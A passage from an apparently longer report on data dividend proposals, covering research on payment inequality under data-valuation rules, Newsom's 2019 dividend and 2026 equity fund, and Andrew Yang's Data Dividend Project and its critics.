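Unequal payments would at least give some people a meaningful amount. Lanier has leaned toward them since 2023, when he began to put the most influential contributors first. The Working Group advised strongly against unequal payments, partly because of a simulation in Vincent, Li and colleagues' *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019). Nicholas Vincent also worked on the group's plan and later wrote with Prewitt about bargaining with AI companies.

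The researchers trained three kinds of model on ten standard datasets, including bank records, medical records, product reviews and pictures of clothing. They used influence functions to estimate how much each piece of data had helped or harmed the model, then turned these scores into shares of a fixed pot of money. Because nobody could owe money, they needed a rule for negative scores.

The choice of rule turned out to matter a great deal, even between rules that both sound fair. Suppose four people have scores of −10, 0, 0 and 1. One rule adds the same amount to every score until the lowest reaches zero, which gives 0, 10, 10 and 11, so three people get almost equal shares. Another rule treats every negative score as zero, so the fourth person gets all the money.

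Vincent and colleagues measured the results with the Gini index, which runs from 0, where everyone gets the same, to 100, where one person gets everything. When each person supplied one piece of data, adding the same amount to every score produced low Gini values. Treating negative scores as zero, or paying for harmful as well as helpful data, raised some values to around 80, about twice the index for US incomes. In one case, a few people earned 25 to 50 times the average payment.

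The payments also differed between groups. When the researchers paid for both helpful and harmful data in a dataset used to predict income, the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. The people in that dataset hadn't done anything to earn more or less, since the data only described them. Lanier wants to reward useful work, but payments based on a score like this can depend on someone's age or sex instead.

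On the Yelp and Amazon review datasets, most of the inequality arose because a few people write most of the reviews. Paying a fixed amount per review produced nearly the same inequality as the gentlest scoring rule. Adding up each reviewer's scores before applying that rule lowered the Gini index to 1.6 or less. Payments based on usefulness therefore don't have to be unequal, but whoever designs the formula has enormous power over who gets paid.

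These models were small by today's standards. The researchers checked some of the estimates by removing a piece of data, retraining the model, and comparing the estimated effect with the actual one. The method worked worst on the neural network, the type most like modern AI, where the correlation was only 0.24, compared with 0.93 for the simplest models. The estimates were much better for the network's most influential examples, so the method suits Lanier's later plan, which concentrates on the most influential contributors, better than a scheme that has to pay everybody.

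A follow-up paper, *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* (Vincent and Hecht, 2023), again found that apparently minor choices had large effects. One such choice is the size of the training sets used to value each example, because an example improves a model more when the model has seen very little data. When examples were measured mainly against small training sets, the most helpful one added about 7 percentage points of accuracy, but the top score against larger sets was only 0.7.

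Vincent and Hecht suggest scoring groups instead of individuals. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for a thousand separate people, but takes only four training runs for two data coalitions. They also expect group scores to make payments more equal, though each coalition would still have to decide how to divide its share among its members. This is the best technical argument for putting a body like a MID between companies and individuals, and none of Newsom's three designs included one.

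### What came of the proposal

After the speech, Steyer expected to introduce a bill within weeks, but Common Sense was still looking for a legislator to sponsor it. State senator Henry Stern made a more modest proposal for a joint committee to study a dividend. Stern told the Los Angeles Times that the question was partly what a selfie is worth, but also what tech companies cost the public and whether they were giving enough back. His proposal cleared a Senate committee in April 2019. There is no sign that the joint committee ever met, and California has never passed a data dividend.

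Chabria (2025) wrote of Newsom's data dividend that "nothing ever came of it" in *Personal data could be even more valuable*, an October 2025 Los Angeles Times column. She blamed this largely on lobbying and money from big tech. When she asked the governor's office whether it was still interested, she got no answer.

Lobbyists were busy in 2019, when six industry-backed privacy bills were still alive in the legislature, but there was hardly a specific dividend plan for them to defeat. Newsom never chose between the designs, and each had a serious problem that nobody in his office publicly tried to solve.

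California instead gave people more power to withhold their data. According to CalMatters, the Delete Act of 2023 set up a website where, from 2026, residents could use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. In June 2026, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* asked readers to help test whether the brokers were complying.

Some companies have begun paying people directly for their data without the state's involvement. Chabria described DrumWave, which wants to license people's data and pay them each time someone uses it. The company was running a trial with Californian rideshare drivers. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) covered a similar business. It also mentioned Vana, the closest of the three to a data union, whose users pool their data and decide together which companies can train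 on it.

Later proposals also applied the Alaskan model to AI companies. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data*, argued that these companies would have nothing without everyone's writing and photographs. Schneier's *The AI Dividend* proposes charging them a small fee for each word or pixel their models produce, which the federal government would split equally among all residents.

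AI has also made the Working Group's tax base seem outdated. A model learns from the writing of millions of people who have never used it, so the number of users is a poor guide to whose data it depends on. In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, Vincent (2026) proposes starting from how capable the model is and presuming that a share of the earnings comes from common data. If an AI system earns $10 billion and the presumed share is half, the company pays tax on $5 billion. If the company can show that it properly licensed half of the data that mattered, it pays tax on $2.5 billion. The presumed share of half is a placeholder, and proving which data mattered would be difficult for the reasons Vincent's simulations showed.

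### Newsom's 2026 call for a stake in AI

Newsom returned to the subject of technology companies' wealth on June 26, 2026, in a Substack essay titled *It's time for a national billionaires' tax and a new social compact*. He called for a "national public equity fund" that would take a major stake in the new economy, so that every American would own a piece of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026) made much the same complaint about the fund's lack of detail that reporters had made about his data dividend in 2019.

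Newsom was joining a debate others had started. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a public wealth fund in April. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half of the largest AI companies' stock for the public through a one-time tax payable in shares. Vincent thinks Sanders's reasons closely match the Working Group's, which would make his bill a better successor to the data dividend than Newsom's fund.

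Newsom argues for the fund on the grounds that AI could bring enormous growth while putting people out of work. He says part of the fund could help a laid-off factory worker in Ohio or a young coder who can't find a job. He doesn't mention people's data in the passage that proposes the fund, and neither does the Associated Press report *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California* (ABC News, 2026). In 2019, he said that Californians should share the wealth because it came from their data. Under the 2026 proposal, Americans would own equal shares of the fund whether or not their work had helped train the models.

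## Yang's data dividend and data as personal property

Andrew Yang made data ownership the center of his policy, whereas Newsom told Californians that their data belonged to them but went no further. In October 2019, while running for president, Yang wrote on Twitter that data was "more valuable than oil" and that he would make it "a property right that each of us shares", according to Wyrich in *Andrew Yang wants people to get paid for data*.

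Chen (2019) counted seven rights in the policy, including rights to know what data a company will collect and how it will use them, to be told when the data change hands, and to download everything in a standard format that another platform can read. These are ordinary privacy rights that people can have without owning their data, so ownership matters mainly for payment. TDWI's *Can Yang Solve the Dilemma of Data Surveillance?* (2019) quotes Yang's promise that people whose data help sell advertisements would get "a slice of every digital ad". A November press release, the Yang Campaign's *Yang Unveils Sweeping Tech Policy, Underscores Data as a Property Right* (2019), promised a "Digital Bill of Rights" covering ownership, control and compensation, but did not specify a payment rate or a body to collect the money.

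The New York Times asked Yang about the practical side that October, in The Privacy Project's *We Talked to Andrew Yang. Here's How He'd Fix the Internet*. The interviewer raised the problems that data are often shared between people and that getting payments from scores of companies to millions of Americans would be a logistical nightmare. Yang answered only the second, calling it a "fairly trivial administrative barrier" because almost half of Americans already received money from the government. He also said that government had to be the counterweight because individual consumers couldn't band together to fix the problem, but eight months later he launched a project that asked them to do so.

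### How the Data Dividend Project was supposed to work

After his campaign ended, Yang founded a nonprofit, Humanity Forward, which he said would focus first on a data dividend. The Data Dividend Project followed on June 22, 2020. It was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and its chief executive was the litigator Enoch Liang. Yang explained the plan in a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Make tech companies pay you for your data*.

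A California resident who signs up on the project's website can name the project as their authorized agent. DeleteMe's *FAQ* quotes the legal definition, which covers any person or registered business that a consumer has authorized to act for them. The project can then ask a company such as Facebook what data it holds on that resident, and tell it to delete the data and not to sell them.

One such request makes no difference to Facebook. But the project would be acting for hundreds of thousands of people, and Facebook would have to choose between paying them and risking the loss of their data. If Facebook agreed to pay, the project would put the deal to its members. Any member could opt out, according to the project's website, as quoted in InsideHook's *Andrew Yang Argues Tech Companies Should Pay You For Your Data*. If the woman in Fresno stayed in, she would be paid through PayPal or Cash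 App. People in most other states could also sign up, but the project could only lobby for a law like California's on their behalf.

The plan's weakness is that it relies on Facebook deciding to pay. The CCPA doesn't require companies to bargain with anyone. Slashdot's *Andrew Yang is Pushing Big Tech To Pay Users For Data* (2020) quotes a report from The Verge, published at the launch, which pointed out that the law contains nothing about paying people not to opt out. The threat of losing data therefore had to be enough to persuade companies to pay.

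The rights to opt out and to delete data probably didn't give Yang's members enough leverage over Facebook and Google. The right to opt out covered only the sale of data, and both companies make most of their money by using data themselves to target advertisements. Deletion would hurt them more, but a member who kept using Facebook would start producing new data the same day. Yang's members would have kept using the platforms even if talks broke down, unlike members of a RadicalxChange data coalition.

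The small size of Yang's project also worked against him. Toulas, in *Andrew Yang Proposes the Introduction of "Data Dividends" in the United States*, uses a figure of 190 million Americans whom Facebook might have to pay. The project's target of one million members would be about half of one percent of them. If those members withheld their data, Facebook could still infer much about them from its other users.

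The project's legal powers were also uncertain. Yang wrote that the authorized agent provision "opens the door" to collective bargaining, but sending a deletion request for someone is a much smaller task than negotiating a price on their behalf. In March 2021, Gilman, Prewitt and colleagues were still debating whether people can delegate their data rights to a bargaining body at all, in *A Conversation about the Delegability of Data Rights*.

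Members could only accept or reject a deal, which gave them less control than they would have in one of RadicalxChange's data coalitions, where members vote on decisions. VICE's *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Isn't Radical, It's Useless* found that the terms of service also included a forced arbitration clause, which generally stops people from taking a dispute to court.

### How much, and for how many

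Yang wanted a million members by the end of 2020, according to The Verge, or within a year, according to Wyrich. His estimates of the payments varied much more. He told The Verge that people might get "$20, $50, or $100", without saying how often, and Toulas took these as yearly sums. That same week, according to Matyus in *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project wants you to get paid*, Yang suggested a minimum of around $10 a month and thousands of dollars a month for some people. Matyus also reported that Californians who signed up then could have their money in days or weeks.

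Only a few people could realistically have received the top of that range. Yang himself valued the trade in data at a little over $200 billion a year. Split among roughly 330 million Americans, that is about $600 each, or $50 a month, if the companies paid out all of it.

VICE objected that the payments were too small to matter. Paying $100 to each of a million people would total $100 million, and Facebook had recently paid a $5 billion fine with little effect. That is a good argument that the dividend was too small to work as a punishment, but $100 a year was a high price for one person's data. At its late-2018 rate, Facebook earned about $140 a year from each North American user, so the payment would take most of what it made from these members. Facebook would do better to refuse, let the project delete their data, and show them less accurate advertisements.

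### Ownership in place of work

| Question | MID (2018) | Yang's 2019 policy | Data Dividend Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Platforms that use the data | Companies that profit from the data | Technology companies, starting in California |
| Who gets the money? | Anyone who joins | Everyone whose data companies use | Members who accept a deal |
| For what? | Everyday activity online as well as deliberate work | Use of something they own | Use of something they own |
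| Through which body? | A MID | None named | The project, as authorized agent |
| Who sets the amount? | The MID and the company, by bargaining | Left open | The project and the company, by bargaining |

The project is much closer to Lanier's ideas than the campaign policy was, because it added collective bargaining. Yang wrote of a "union of consumers" that would set a price together and pass the money on. Like a MID, the union would get its power from withholding data.

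Yang and Lanier disagree about why people should be paid for data. The Living Library's *The Data Dividend Project* reproduces the project's own description, in which people generate data "simply by going about the business of living". On this view, someone walking around with a phone has the same kind of claim to payment as a translator, whereas Lanier bases the claim on having done something useful.

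The difference affects how long people can keep earning. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who founded a data rights nonprofit, told VICE that a company that buys his location data for one month can work out where he lives, whether he smokes and where he shops. It doesn't need to buy the next month's data. A translator, by contrast, has something new to sell whenever the news changes.

Yang and Lanier also disagree about basic income. Yang wanted to give every American adult $1,000 a month, with the data dividend on top. Lanier considers basic income unstable, according to the Foresight Institute.

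Some critics still group Yang's and Lanier's approaches together. In Malwarebytes' *'Data as property' promises fix for privacy problems, but could deepen inequality* (2019), the media scholar Ulises Mejias names both men as "progressive" figures who would fix the system by paying people for their data. He thinks the surveillance would continue, and "they would just be paying us to put up with them". Phenomenal World's *Data as Property?* (2020) groups Yang's data ownership with Glen Weyl's labor market for data as "propertarian" reforms, since both accept mass data collection and ask for a share of the proceeds. It adds that lawyers can easily turn labor into property, as when partners in a law firm contribute work but take their pay as owners.

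This grouping is fair to Lanier's views in 2018, when he proposed paying people for everyday activity online. It fits his later views badly, because no one has to spy on a translator to learn from her published sentences.

### The evidence that Lanier influenced Yang

The best evidence that Lanier influenced Yang is a remark in the New York Times interview. Yang said that he had recently talked to a researcher and that "she described a concept called data dignity", which he thought "really says it all". The term comes from Lanier's circle, so some of Lanier's thinking probably reached Yang through her. But Yang didn't name her, and the pronoun rules out Lanier and Weyl. He also did little with the idea, saying that technology companies were depriving people of their dignity and then arguing for ownership of data.

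In the op-ed, Yang wrote that "economists and technologists" had long called for data unions. That description fits Weyl, an economist, and Lanier, a technologist, but it also fits many other people. Yang credited only Newsom by name, for suggesting that companies pay consumers.

Yang is not known to have named Lanier or Weyl in any statement. The omission has some significance because he did credit others in the Times interview, where he named the design ethicist Tristan Harris and the investor Albert Wenger as sources of other ideas. The word "dividend" does not point to Lanier either, since Yang already called his basic income a "freedom dividend" and the journalist was the first to say "data dividend" in the interview.

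The evidence that Lanier influenced Yang is weak and all second-hand. If Lanier's circle gave Yang a substantial idea, it was more likely the union than the property right.

### Selling privacy

Paying people for their data gives them a reason to give up their privacy, and the people who most need money have the strongest reason. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Malwarebytes that parents struggling to feed their children would say yes before hearing the price. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that her location might sell for a penny, but that no amount would make her comfortable with selling it. EFF had already warned, when Newsom proposed his dividend, that such payments would divide people into privacy "haves" and "have-nots", although California's constitution guarantees privacy to everyone.

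The Times put this objection to Yang. He replied that there would be "less of a sense of desperation" if everybody got $1,000 a month, and that people who want to share their private lives are entitled to. His first point is sensible, since a parent with a guaranteed income can more easily turn down $10. But the Data Dividend Project came without a basic income, and Yang launched it during a pandemic that had put millions of Americans out of work, an especially bad time to rely on poor people feeling free to refuse. In his second point, Yang assumes that a sale exposes only the seller. As RadicalxChange argues, it often exposes other people too.

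In *Unpermissioned research*, Doctorow (2026) argues that selling privacy could make poor people poorer. Companies already use personal data to work out the highest price someone will pay and the lowest wage they will accept. One of his examples is a fast-food app that can add a dollar to the price of a breakfast burrito when the customer has just been paid. Someone who sells their data therefore ends up with less money and has to sell more. Ten of these one-dollar increases would cancel out Yang's minimum monthly payment.

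Yang could answer that people already trade their privacy for free services, so turning down the money would leave them under surveillance and unpaid. Doctorow argues that privacy shouldn't have a price, any more than a kidney should. The critics in VICE similarly wanted strict limits on what companies may collect, with penalties large enough to hurt them.

The critics have a strong case on location and medical records.

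The objection has much less force for product reviews and translations, because people publish them on purpose. It is therefore a stronger objection to Yang's proposal, whose property right covers all personal data, than to Lanier's later plan. Doctorow himself thinks creative workers will lose their fight with AI companies if they rely on property rights instead of labor rights.

### What came of the project

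Within months, Yang was describing the project more modestly. In AdExchanger's *Andrew Yang*, an account of a talk in autumn 2020, he said that joining meant supporting data rights laws and hearing about class actions. He pointed to a $650 million settlement that would pay Facebook users in Illinois up to $400 each. But those payments were compensation for Facebook's misuse of scans of people's faces, not a negotiated price for the scans or a share of the income from them.

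By then Yang also chaired the advisory board of Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020. The measure expanded the CCPA and set up a state privacy agency, according to CalPrivacy's *2025 annual report*. It also extended the right to opt out to cover some sharing of data for targeted advertising, which closed part of the gap in Yang's plan, but it still didn't require any company to pay.

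The last dated sign of activity is an online discussion on November 18, 2020, which CoinDesk (2020) advertised with Liang as a speaker. There is no public membership figure, no record that any company bargained with the project or paid its members, and no known closing date. A private deal is possible but unlikely, because Yang was counting on the first members to tell their friends about the money and so had a strong reason to publicize any payment.

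Yang had wanted companies to pay users through their authorized agents. Such agents did find a use, but a more modest one. Consumer Reports, the product-testing nonprofit, ran a service that sent opt-out and deletion requests for people. Its *Reflections on Two Years of Operating an Authorized Agent Service* explains that it added a paid version after two years, so some users were paying their agent.

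Yang returned to data unions in October 2022, when he became an adviser to Pool Data, a company that built payment systems and other tools for them. Its chief executive, Shiv Malik, had criticized Yang's project in *Data Ownership Should Be About Software, Not Lawsuits* (2020), arguing that the data dividend wasn't enough to put users back in control. In CoinDesk's *Andrew Yang, an Ex-US Presidential Candidate, Joins Web3 Platform Pool Data* (2022), Malik said that data unions had no good way to make millions of small payments, the barrier that Yang had called trivial in 2019. Yang said in a statement that consumers should pool their data and form unions that "can negotiate collectively", the closest he has come to describing a MID.

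Yang's recent proposals don't depend on anyone owning data. In March 2026 Fortune reported that he wanted the United States to stop taxing labor and tax AI instead. He now runs Noble Mobile, a phone company that gives customers money back. He thinks startups should lower the cost of living for people whose wages AI pushes down (Herrera, *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*, 2026). In August he proposed $15,000 for families (Scripps News, *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy*, 2026). It is unclear whether he still wants a data dividend as well.
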